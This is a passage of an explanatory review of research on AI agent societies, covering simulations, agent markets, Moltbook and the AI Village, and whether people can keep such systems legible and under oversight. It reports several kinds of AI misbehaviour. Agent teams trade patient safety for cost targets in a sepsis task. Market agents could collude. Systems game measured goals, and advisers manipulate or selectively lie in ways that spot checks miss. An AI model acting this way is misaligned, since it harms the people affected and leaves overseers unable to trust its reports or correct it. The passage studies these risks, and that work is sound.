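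To test what the notes contributed, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write notes but never see them. Groups in that version had the least division of labour and the least shared memory, and the population split into the most groups, about 17 on average. Both versions used the same model, so its training alone cannot explain the difference. Agents seem to organise better when they can read what others have written.

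Better organisation did not mean longer survival, however:

| Version of the world | Average survival (steps) | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notes invisible | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Physical rules only, no guidance | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

Populations that could not read notes survived the longest, which the researchers attribute to having less information to process. Agents told to be creative wrote many notes but neglected to look for food. Each version was run only five times, so the results are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that a society with more written rules works better.

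Groups were most aggressive where food was plentiful, and the researchers conclude that scarcity encourages cooperation. But agents in that version could also see their last 20 steps instead of only the last one, so food may not have been the cause.

### A market inside a team

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, gave agents a shared job and used a market to choose which of them would work on it next. For maths problems, the group began with planners, executors and verifiers, each of which could write only a few sentences at a time. At every step, the agents that judged their own skills relevant bid in an auction, and the highest bidder did the next piece of work. The winner paid its bid to the agent that had worked before it, and the agent that finished the task collected the reward.

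Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a verifier bids 6, and a right answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, so it gains 3. The executor receives 6 from the verifier, so it gains 1. The verifier receives the 10 for a right answer, so it gains 4, but if the answer is wrong, it loses 6. An agent therefore earns money by leaving the problem in a state that another agent will pay to work on.

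Agents also pay rent, and the system removes those that run out of money. The new agents it adds are either variations on the richest agents or corrected versions of failed ones.

The system chooses the agents' bids for them. It sets each newcomer's bid slightly above its rivals' bids and never changes it, which guarantees the newcomer at least one attempt. Agents whose bids are too high for the value of their work go bankrupt. Qi and colleagues also tried letting language models set the bids, but the fixed rule worked better. People also write all the other rules of the market. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that one of the researchers hopes later agents will propose changes to those rules.

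Because the designers supplied the starting roles, the market mostly refined them. In a test on scientific questions, one family of executors began with four general instructions and ended with eight. The additions included checks that had previously needed a separate verifier. The organisation became simpler because the executor had become more complicated. On one late task, a planner, an executor and an answering agent did all the work, although 14 agents were available.

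Chains of work hardly got shorter in Qi and colleagues' figures, although they describe a trend towards shorter chains. Among the ten successful tasks they list, the first five took 5.0 steps on average and the last five took 4.8. One late task took ten steps because the agents still needed background research and several rounds of checking.

Adding a generalist also did not displace the specialists. In a test on company filings, each agent could use only one of four tools until the researchers added a generalist that could use all four. The generalist multiplied briefly but soon fell back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's instructions had to cover many jobs and became less precise. All the agents ran on the same model, so copies can specialise usefully if they have different instructions and tools. Imas and colleagues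 left out this possibility when they treated a thousand copies as no more competent than one.

The market's effect on performance is less clear. On competition maths problems, the model working alone solved 51.9 per cent. The best team run solved 57.0 per cent, but the average run solved only 43.9 per cent. On the company filings, the average team scored 52.5 per cent and the single agent 45.0 per cent, but the test had only 20 questions, so the difference is one or two answers.

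The bidding may also matter less than the turnover of agents. The average score on the company filings fell to 48.0 per cent without auctions and to 26.0 per cent without corrected versions of failed agents. John notes that the researchers still plan to compare a team with a single agent that has the same computing budget.

In theory, their system also has a weakness that human markets share. Bankruptcy removes an agent that bids too much and contributes too little, but a group of colluding agents can survive as long as it does not lose money overall, and could even form a monopoly. Preventing this would probably require a rule against collusion and a way to detect it.

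### Two agents and one program

Teams without a market often have little more than a way to send messages. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes CooperBench, a set of more than 650 programming tasks for two agents. The agents worked at the same time and could message each other, and researchers then merged their code. Two agents did worse together than one did alone, and the best agents lost nearly half their ability when they shared the work.

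Being able to send messages made almost no difference. One agent warned that an edit would conflict with its own work, but its partner made the edit anyway. Other agents repeated unimportant updates, left questions unanswered or failed to do what they had promised.

The researchers chose tasks in which the two agents' work was likely to overlap, so teams would probably do better on work that divides cleanly. They recommend training agents to cooperate, but also suggest signed agreements and regular checks that the agents' parts still fit together.

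### Responsibility in larger teams

A team can also be less careful than any of its members would be alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, one of five from the AI company Anthropic.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each of the other 73 patients, the average cost would be $1,445.

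The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model does not reliably make a safer team, and a team's safety on one task is a poor predictor of its safety on another.

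Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Each programmer had one part of the system to write, and teams were less likely than the single agent to test the whole system, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix the problem after noticing it. Adjusting for these three behaviours cut the single agent's advantage across the five models from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

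The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the models, but neither chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote down what safety required of the whole system and made one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change any part of the code. Either measure alone gave uneven results. The safety lead made the team more likely to test the whole system, while the document appears to have made the programmers more cautious. Even together, the two measures closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on the news task.

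An equivalent arrangement worked in a different kind of job, writing consulting proposals. Teams using Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the proposals, some of them for clients with unethical requests, such as help avoiding sanctions. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' ethical scores above a single agent's.

The managers appointed safety leads because they were following instructions in their prompts, so the experiments do not show that agents would create such an institution themselves. The experiments are still good evidence that a small institution can help a team, at least one made of Anthropic's models. The teams in all these studies were small, so it is also unclear how such institutions scale. A team of a thousand agents might need a whole safety department, with its own managers and disputes over who is responsible.

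### What counts as a society

Teams like these would not count as societies under the four conditions that Lee and colleagues set: individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and sustained interaction on a large scale. The agents' objectives can be alike, as when every trader wants to make a profit, but each agent must be able to pursue its own even against the interests of others. The system that hosts the agents must settle conflicts and attach consequences to rule violations. Trading algorithms that carry out fixed strategies lack autonomy, so a market of them is a society of the firms that own them. Chatbots that serve billions of people operate on a large scale but have no lasting influence on each other.

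In most of the social simulations that Lee and colleagues review, the agents have no individual objectives, and the economic experiments they review tend to be small and tightly restricted. On Moltbook, a large social network for agents, outsiders cannot easily tell how much people direct what the agents write.

The newer simulations have gaps as well. Srinivasan's programmers all worked towards one set of goals. The agents in *TerraLingua* were more like a real society, since each had to keep itself alive, but each run started with only 20 agents and nobody enforced any rules.

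If a population must have rules to count as a society, studying only societies cannot show whether agents would develop rules without help. A world with almost no rules is more useful for finding out whether agents will create institutions.

### Chance, training data and AI observers

A striking event in a simulation may also be an accident. Alisch and colleagues point out that most published findings about simulated societies come from a single run. Across their own ten runs, 544 different pairs formed sustained ties at least once, but only 23 did so in four or more runs. Someone who watched only one run would have seen about 81 of these pairs and couldn't have told which would form again. The dispute between commands and manifestos in *TerraLingua* comes from one run and might not happen in another.

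Judging what happened is also difficult because a single run can produce thousands of notes. *TerraLingua* used Claude models to label events in the logs, using a fixed list that included cooperation, hierarchy and division of labour. A model given "hierarchy" as an option may apply it whenever an agent uses a commanding tone, even if no hierarchy has formed.

The way the researchers defined groups causes a similar problem. They identified groups partly by which agents met and exchanged notes, so members were bound to read more of each other's notes than outsiders did. Yet they report that 41 per cent of the agents in a group read its notes, compared with 6 per cent of outsiders, and treat this difference as a sign of shared memory.

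The agents also knew a lot about human societies before the simulation started. Their notes included manifestos and a wiki, and an urgent alert about food ended with "Best regards". The agents may have been reproducing familiar kinds of document instead of working out what their situation required, a doubt Barrie and Törnberg also raised about naming games. Training may also have suppressed conflict. Theft, deception and killing were rare, which the researchers link to training that makes models cooperative.

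Agents in real jobs will share this training, but an agent with a name, a personality and a limited lifespan in a strange world has more cues to act out a story than one that processes invoices. Comparisons between versions of a simulation are more reliable evidence than a memorable event in one version, because the model was trained on the same stories in each. The effects of readable notes and of a safety lead were found through such comparisons, but the manifestos were not.

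## Live populations of AI agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is much less controlled than a simulation, where the designers decide what the agents can do and when the run ends. Its agents have many different owners and no common task, and no researcher sets the rules. As on Reddit, they write posts, comment, vote and create communities on particular topics, while people are only supposed to watch. If capable agents built institutions whenever enough of them met, Moltbook would be a good place to see it happen.

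Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Once an owner adds Moltbook's instructions, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from the site and follows it. The steps include reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

The active population is much smaller than the number of registered agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports about 2.6 million registered agents, but only 38,830 had written a post by 8 February, when its data end. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 that posted or commented at least once in the first eight months. It also cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each.

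### Many agents, little influence

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed the agents. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two posts with the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1, and unrelated posts have a score close to 0.

The researchers averaged each day's posts and compared the averages across days. After the first few days, the similarity was close to 1, but the similarity between individual posts stayed low. The agents as a group kept discussing the same mix of subjects, but they did not start to write alike.

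The steady average is weaker evidence of a settled society than it seems. If the mix of subjects never changes, two random posts have an average similarity of s, and each day has N posts, the similarity between two daily averages is roughly

s / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If s is 0.2, this gives 0.71 for days with 10 posts and more than 0.999 for days with 10,000. The number of agents taking part in discussions rose from 19 on 28 January to more than 23,000 on 4 February, so the average would have become steadier even if no agent had reacted to any other.

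The tests on individual agents are more informative. Li, Li and Zhou took each agent with at least ten posts and compared the first half of its posts with the second. The changes were modest and had no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it.

To test the effect of votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the most and least popular 30 per cent. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the popular ones and further from the unpopular ones. As a comparison, they randomly shuffled the posts' scores and repeated the calculation. The results were almost the same, so votes had no visible effect on what agents wrote. Commenting had no visible effect either. An agent's next 20 posts were no closer to the post it had commented on than its previous 20 had been.

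The researchers looked for leaders by mapping who replied to whom each day. They ranked the agents with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, which gives more weight to attention from agents that receive a lot of attention themselves. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and the group changed from day to day.

Finally, the team published 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. The low comment rate may have been normal for the site, since Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that the share of posts with at least one comment fell from 90 to 32 per cent after 5 February. The invented recommendations are better evidence than the lack of comments that the agents had no common knowledge of who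 was influential, although 12 days is a short time to build a reputation.

### Human-like patterns

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analysed about 4 million posts and 19 million comments on Moltbook and found that it resembles human social media in several ways. A few posts attracted huge discussions, while most attracted very little. A ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Voting, however, differed from that on Reddit, where a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has only about six times as many. The researchers ruled out several explanations, such as hidden downvotes, but did not find the cause.

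This is consistent with Li, Li and Zhou, because attention can follow human-like patterns even if the agents don't influence each other. A feed that shows new and popular posts first could produce much of the same result with agents that don't remember one another.

The findings about hierarchy are also compatible. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that a hierarchy formed within 12 days. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent of agents accounted for 29 per cent of engagement over a month, and for an even larger share of the positions that connect other agents. Both studies measured inequality, whereas Li, Li and Zhou asked whether the same agents stayed on top. Engagement can be very unequal in every period even if the top agents keep changing.

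*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of shared norms among AI agents. The researchers sorted the posts in 189 communities into groups of similar posts and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear convention. In 130 of the communities, at least one group did. Agents also objected when automated posts for creating crypto tokens flooded the site. In communities unrelated to crypto, 305 of the 886 posts about the flood were complaints. One agent wrote that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", meaning blocks of computer data.

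A recurring type of post is a modest kind of norm, and agents may write the same type of post because they had similar training or followed the same template. Most communities also had no clear subject, and the travel community had no posts about travel. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified the posts in 863 communities and found that 92.5 per cent of the communities covered nearly every topic.

The studies disagree about whether agents respond to rewards. Feng and colleagues conclude that they respond strongly. After their most popular post, 71 per cent of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less like their persona descriptions than their earlier posts had been. But agents in the same data drifted from their personas during their first week anyway, so a comparison before and after almost any post might have found a similar change.

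Feng and colleagues also report that the agents with the highest scores wrote about 60 per cent of their posts after their most popular one, compared with about 35 per cent for agents with lower scores. If the most popular post came at a random moment, about half of an agent's posts would follow it, so many of the lower-scoring agents posted less after their success. The test by Li, Li and Zhou is more convincing because it compares real votes with shuffled ones, though it covers only what agents wrote about, not how often they posted.

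In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (first released as *Molt Dynamics*), Yee and Koh (2026) looked for roles among 90,704 agents. A program sorted the agents into six groups by their position in the network of replies. One group, whose members did very little, contained 93.5 per cent of the agents, and another contained a single agent. These roles are positions in a network, so they give little evidence of whether the agents divided up any work.

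Yee and Koh also searched 60,045 technical discussions for collaboration. Only 164 met their criteria of at least three agents, five comments and 30 minutes of activity. They scored each of these on the quality of its comments and on whether it contained valid code and tests. Only 11 (6.7 per cent) earned at least half marks, and the average score was well below that of similar threads with one agent. Groups may have taken on harder problems than single agents did, and the score undervalues useful advice that contains no code, but there was still little sign of organised work.

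### Rules from a checklist

The ties between agents on Moltbook are very thin, even though its thousands of communities, voting system and public profiles make it look institutionally complex. In data from Moltbook's first 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. Only 3.3 per cent of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 22 per cent on Twitter and 30 to 60 per cent in other human communities. Other studies of Moltbook found that about 1 to 3 per cent of links were mutual.

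Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with activity on the site to find out where the agents' behaviour came from. On 8 February, the operators limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. About 63 per cent of all posts went to one general community, partly because it was the only one the example code used.

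The operators also banned crypto promotion from the general community. Daily crypto posts there fell by 83 per cent, but other posting declined too, so crypto's share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. After more rule changes later that month, the share rose to 53 per cent. Several things changed at once, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of each rule. The drop in first-day actions is the clearest sign of a rule's effect, because it closely matches the new limits.

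Much of Moltbook's order therefore came from a few human-written files that thousands of agents read. The site is an extreme version of the central hub, and it is poor evidence about the rules agents would make for themselves.

### The people behind the viral episodes

In Moltbook's first week, agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, declare hostility to humanity and invent secret languages. The evidence of human involvement makes it hard to accept the site as an "objective, uninfluenced view" of how autonomous systems organise themselves, although *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that the research literature treats it as one.

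In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. The test divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3, though both average 4 hours. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, Li classed those below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 per cent) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8 per cent).

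None of six viral episodes on Moltbook began with a clearly autonomous agent. Ning Li linked four of them to people, including the creation of a religion whose founding post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain". In a fifth, agents talked about "my human", which echoed suggestions in Moltbook's instructions. The origin of the sixth, which involved secret languages, remained unclear.

A 44-hour shutdown in early February provided a check on the method, because agents needed new login details afterwards. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 88 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 37 per cent overall. This suggests that people were restarting them by hand. But Ning Li also reports an unusually high share of regular agents over the three days after the restart and says that those agents did not need a manual reset, which conflicts with the first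 explanation.

Irregular timing can also come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of 100 of the most active agents, even though many typically acted more than once a minute. The exact percentages in Ning Li's study are therefore doubtful.

Other evidence supports the broader conclusion. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft et al., 2026) cites evidence that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. A security flaw let people post as any agent they chose. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in the early data and posted nearly all of those comments on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart, which suggests a common operator. People probably started many of the episodes that made Moltbook famous, although they could not have written most of its millions of comments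 themselves.

The number of agents active on the site in a week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell more than tenfold, according to De Marzo, Marin and Garcia. By early October 2026, the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day. The general patterns of attention persisted through the decline, so they do not depend on many new agents joining. Lasting institutions are still unlikely to form in a population that most members soon leave.

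### The AI Village

The AI Village, which the organisation Sage opened in April 2025, is a far smaller live population, but its agents have a common goal. Models from competing developers each control a computer and share a group chat. Sage gives them a real project to work on for days or weeks while the public watches.

In the first project, four agents raised about $2,000 in a month for a charity they chose. They kept shared documents and wrote notes to themselves because they could not hold weeks of work in memory. They also divided some of the work. For example, one agent represented the group on Reddit until Reddit suspended its account. For a later project, the agents organised a story reading in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

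These habits are closer to organisation than almost anything on Moltbook, but Sage supplied the goal and the chat, and people sometimes helped. A handful of agents also has little need for layers of authority, so the Village is better evidence of how agents share work than of how they would govern a large population.

### Whether a shared task creates structure

The contrast between the two populations suggests that structure forms when agents share a task with consequences. An agent that needs another agent's work has a reason to remember who does what and to check the result, while an agent on Moltbook loses nothing by ignoring every reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues similarly attribute the empty interactions partly to the agents' lack of real goals.

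Simon (2026) reports in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the roughly 1,200 agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident developed roles, coordinators and identity checks within days. But the delegation was temporary, and investigators warned that they might have overstated the coordination.

A reward is not enough to produce a division of labour if each agent can collect it alone. The crypto tokens gave Moltbook's agents something to gain, and on 9 February they published more than 356,000 token posts, or 96 per cent of that day's total. They were all doing the same thing, so they had no need to divide the work. A shared task is not always enough either, since pairs of coding agents often failed to coordinate on one program. Some kinds of structure may not require a shared task. Simulated agents with no task still settled on a few regular partners, and rivalry among trading programs led people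 to create specialised roles around them.

Copying is a simpler explanation for some of the same patterns. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, built three models in which agents copy whatever they see around them. Each model had only one adjustable number, but together they reproduced most of the collective structure of one live population. Copying can easily explain why agents use the same format or gather in the same place, but it explains a division of labour less well, because that requires an agent to notice what others are doing and do something else.

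The existing cases cannot settle the matter because they differ in the agents' models, memories, instructions and amounts of human help, as well as in the task. A better test would use identical populations and separately vary whether the agents depend on a joint result and whether they can see each other's work. Each version would need many runs, and the designers should not assign the agents roles.

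If the shared task matters most, lasting roles should appear mainly in groups that depend on a joint result. If copying matters most, similar patterns should appear wherever agents can see each other's work, even when their tasks are unrelated, and showing agents a different early example should change those patterns. Researchers could also remove a coordinator halfway through. If another agent took over because the work needed it, that would be good evidence that coordinator was a real role, especially if the replacement had never seen the first coordinator work.

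A similar trial on Moltbook could assign joint projects to a random selection of agents and have the rest work alone. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes that a success rate above 25 per cent on cooperative tasks would show coordination strong enough to support institutions; Yee and Koh found a rate of 6.7 per cent. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since an easy task could produce a high rate without any organisation. A more informative trial would test whether the groups did better than single agents with the same computing budget, and whether they kept their roles and rules for the next project.

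## Whether people could still understand and oversee such a society

Trials like these would work only if researchers could follow what the agents were doing. On Moltbook they can, because the posts are public and mostly in plain language. In a large economy where agents dealt with each other privately, researchers might be unable to, as might the regulators, customers and voters who had to live with the results. People's ability to oversee such an economy depends on how easily they can see and understand what the agents do, as well as on how complex the economy is.

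### The forest that officials could read

The idea of legibility comes from the political scientist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that authorities simplify a society so that they can read it, and that they lose useful knowledge in the process. He opens with a 1686 proposal for an annual census that would have let Louis XIV review the state of his whole kingdom in an hour without leaving his office.

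Scott's first long example is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials mainly wanted to know how much money their timber would bring in each year. That figure left out the leaves that people fed to their cattle, the bark they used for medicine and the sap they made into resin. To make the figure more accurate, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, so the number of nails used of each colour gave the number of trees of that size. Mathematicians then calculated how much timber a standard tree contained, and foresters could estimate the yield of a whole forest from tables.

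Foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species in straight rows, all at the same time. Inexperienced crews could look after the new forest by following a few written rules. Experiments also became easier, because a forester who tried a fertiliser knew that little else varied between the trees. The first crop took about 80 years to mature and was very profitable. But local people lost their grazing, food and medicines, and many of the stands grew much worse in the second generation. The damage took about a century to become obvious.

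A regulator of AI agents could repeat both steps by first requiring agents to report every deal on a form with ten fields, and later banning any deal that did not fit the form. Suppose a flood closes a bridge, and a supplier's agent offers half the goods now and the rest by boat at a price that depends on the weather. The form has no field for that, so the agents either drop the deal or describe it as something else. Such rules would make the economy easier to supervise but worse at handling surprises.

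Scott called the practical knowledge that such schemes ignore "metis". *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) explains that he considered it indispensable in unpredictable conditions. He thought legibility made large-scale social engineering possible, but that the worst disasters also required planners with great faith in their own designs, an authoritarian state to carry them out and a public too weak to resist. Legibility therefore helps anyone trying to monitor or control a society, whether that is a safety inspector or a dictator.

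### Four combinations of complexity and legibility

A society can become simpler without becoming easier to understand. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Legible | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | A shop posts one price for everybody | A thousand copies agree at once for reasons nobody can see |
| **Complex** | A country publishes its laws with an index and past rulings | Thousands of companies' agents make private deals in formats that only they can read |

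A customer can read a posted price in a second and predict what the next customer will pay. But the customer can't tell from the price how the shop set it, so even a posted price makes only some parts of the shop's pricing easy to understand.

The copies are just as simple to describe, since they all do the same thing, but an observer could not say why they do it or when they would stop. Testing one copy alone might not help, as the naming games showed. Merged agents could be even harder to inspect, because the bargains between their founders would no longer exist as separate documents.

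With patience, a reader of a published legal code can learn who passed each clause and how courts have applied it. Someone investigating a web of private deals would not know where to start, however patient they were. An economy of AI agents could move towards such a web without anyone intending it, if every pair of agents found a slightly faster way to write its own contracts.

### Institutions that outrun human understanding

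In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described one way people could lose control. He distinguished goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Police can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes they prevent, for example. Machine learning is good at improving a number by trying many strategies and keeping those that work, and some strategies for lowering reported crime involve discouraging people from reporting it.

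At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the system grows more complex, finding a better measure becomes too hard for people to do unaided, so they hand that job to AI as well. But they have to judge the AI's repairs by some measure too, and that measure can fail in the same way. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that something has failed, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. The Prussian foresters were in a similar position for the first 80 years, although AIs, unlike trees, can act to improve the figures.

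In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch tells a story in which firms adopt software that manages staff, and those that automate most do best. The automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail of what the firms are doing. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them.

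In another version of the story, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries then relax these rules to attract business, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch argues that competition pushes towards the same result whichever firm or government takes each step. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will probably still get there if one of them wanders off.

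Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to governments and culture. They argue that large institutions have never served people perfectly, but have had to serve them to some extent because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that lives on oil revenue, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. If AI did most of the work, every government could come to depend less on its citizens in the same way.

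This would be harder to reverse if people no longer understood how their society worked. AIs that drafted and interpreted laws might write them to suit other machines, and citizens could then not follow them without an AI's help. Officials could still review an AI's decisions in principle, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition".

None of these accounts is evidence that the outcome is likely. Christiano and Critch tell stories to show how a failure could happen, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Critch's story also doesn't rule out an automated company that works faithfully for its shareholders. Such a company could join the same network and be just as efficient, and its shareholders could spend the profits on things that people want.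 That would do little for people without shares, though, and the shareholders would still need a way to tell a faithful company from one that only looked faithful.

A broader objection is that people have never understood the systems they live in. A customer can buy a coffee without knowing anything about the farmers, shippers and agricultural scientists who made it possible. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the older example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy.

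Ignorance of the whole is indeed normal and often harmless. But somebody understood each part of the coffee trade, and people in every part could complain, strike or refuse an order. The scribe's masters also needed scribes. The arguments of Christiano, Critch and Kulveit are most convincing for a system whose parts people don't understand and which they don't help to run. If people still understood the parts or helped to run the system, they would have some means of correcting it.

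### When all the agents fail together

The opposite worry is that society becomes too uniform. Suppose 1,000 agents process a company's insurance claims, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and more than 25 hardly ever do. When customers complain, the company moves their claims to agents that still work. If the agents are copies that all fail for the same reason, the average is still ten failures a day, but none fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the other, leaving no working agents to take over the claims.

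Such a failure can also be hard to see. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when copies all make the same mistake, they confidently agree with each other and none reports a problem. A supervisor who treats agreement as a sign of quality would be most reassured when all the copies were wrong. Vaid's copied cheats would have looked like a consensus to anyone who saw only the results.

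Different kinds of system can also fail together if they depend on each other. Christiano imagines a war, natural disaster or cyberattack that puts a few automated systems in conditions they were not trained for. Their mistakes create strange conditions for other systems, which then fail too. By that stage, he thinks, people might rely on automation too heavily to manage without it. Testing each model separately would not reveal this danger, and Hammond and colleagues criticise developers for testing this way when their systems will soon interact.

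Uniform agents also make it easier for a few people to hold power. A company with a million human employees has to persuade most of them to accept a new policy, and some will refuse or talk to a journalist. The owner of a million copies of one AI may only have to edit one set of instructions. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and those people could disobey. Replacing them with copies of an AI might remove that limit, unless the model refused. In that case, all the copies would probably refuse together, and the power would lie with whoever had trained them.

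This kind of society could be very legible to its owner. Scott compares the planted forest to an army at the disposal of a single commander, and a population of copies with identical instructions and complete logs would suit such a commander. Everyone else might see only that the agents agreed. Whether simpler institutions would be easier to oversee, as many hope, therefore depends on who has access to the logs.

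### Asking an AI to explain

AI could also help people understand complicated systems. A tenant who cannot read 60 pages of housing law could ask an assistant which clauses matter, and a regulator could ask one to summarise a million contracts and pick out the unusual ones. A more complex society might then be easier to understand in practice than today's, in which most people never read the contracts they sign.

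The objection is that people would have to trust the explainer. Christiano imagines investors who try to use their wealth to change the world, but whose advisers merely convince them that they have succeeded. He argues that catching a manipulative system depends on having information that the system lacks. If the systems are cleverer than people, other AIs have to do the catching, and people then have the same doubts about those AIs.

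Trust need not be blind, because checking an explanation is often easier than producing it. An assistant that names the clause behind each statement lets the tenant look it up. If 5 per cent of an assistant's statements were false, a person who checked 60 of them at random would find at least one false statement about 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Spot checks work well for catching an AI assistant that makes frequent careless errors, but badly for catching one that lies or omits facts selectively. If a report of 10,000 statements contained a single crucial lie, checking 60 statements at random would have a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it. The checks would also miss anything the assistant left out, because they only test statements that are in the report.

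People could ask a second assistant to check the first one's report for lies and omissions. This helps if the two come from different developers and are not rewarded for agreeing. It also helps if both can see the original records, because an assistant that relies only on another agent's account can repeat a lie without detecting it. Even good access to records may become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving frontier models are weakening.

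Explainers are likely to help most where the record is public, as with a legal code. They offer much less protection in a network of private deals, where the agents that made the deals may be the only source of information about them.

### Records, limits and people to blame

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep agent societies open to inspection, but all of them add rules or restrictions, which can also fail. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, therefore examines failures in the controls as well as in how agents interact.

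The most basic proposal is to give agents identifiers and keep records of what they do. An identifier works like a number plate, which lets the police trace a car to its owner. A name alone proves very little, as the security flaw on Moltbook showed. A useful identifier would need to lead to the agent's owner, the version of the model and the instructions in force at the time. The instructions matter because two copies of the same model can behave in opposite ways if their instructions differ.

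Storing the records would be easier than reading them. A million agents that each made 100 deals a day would produce 100 million records a day. An inspector who read one a minute for eight hours would read 480, so reading them all would take more than 200,000 inspectors. About 21 inspectors could read one record in every 10,000. Most records would therefore be useful only after something had gone wrong and investigators knew where to look.

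Keeping records could also compromise privacy. A log of a negotiation might reveal the highest price a buyer was willing to pay, which would be useful to a rival or the next seller. The records could stay sealed until a court asked for them, but then researchers and journalists could not use them to find problems nobody had reported.

Large-scale record-keeping in financial markets has had mixed results. The records show who did what, but investigators still have to work out why it mattered. Detailed records revealed the speed races in London, yet explaining the flash crash still took years.

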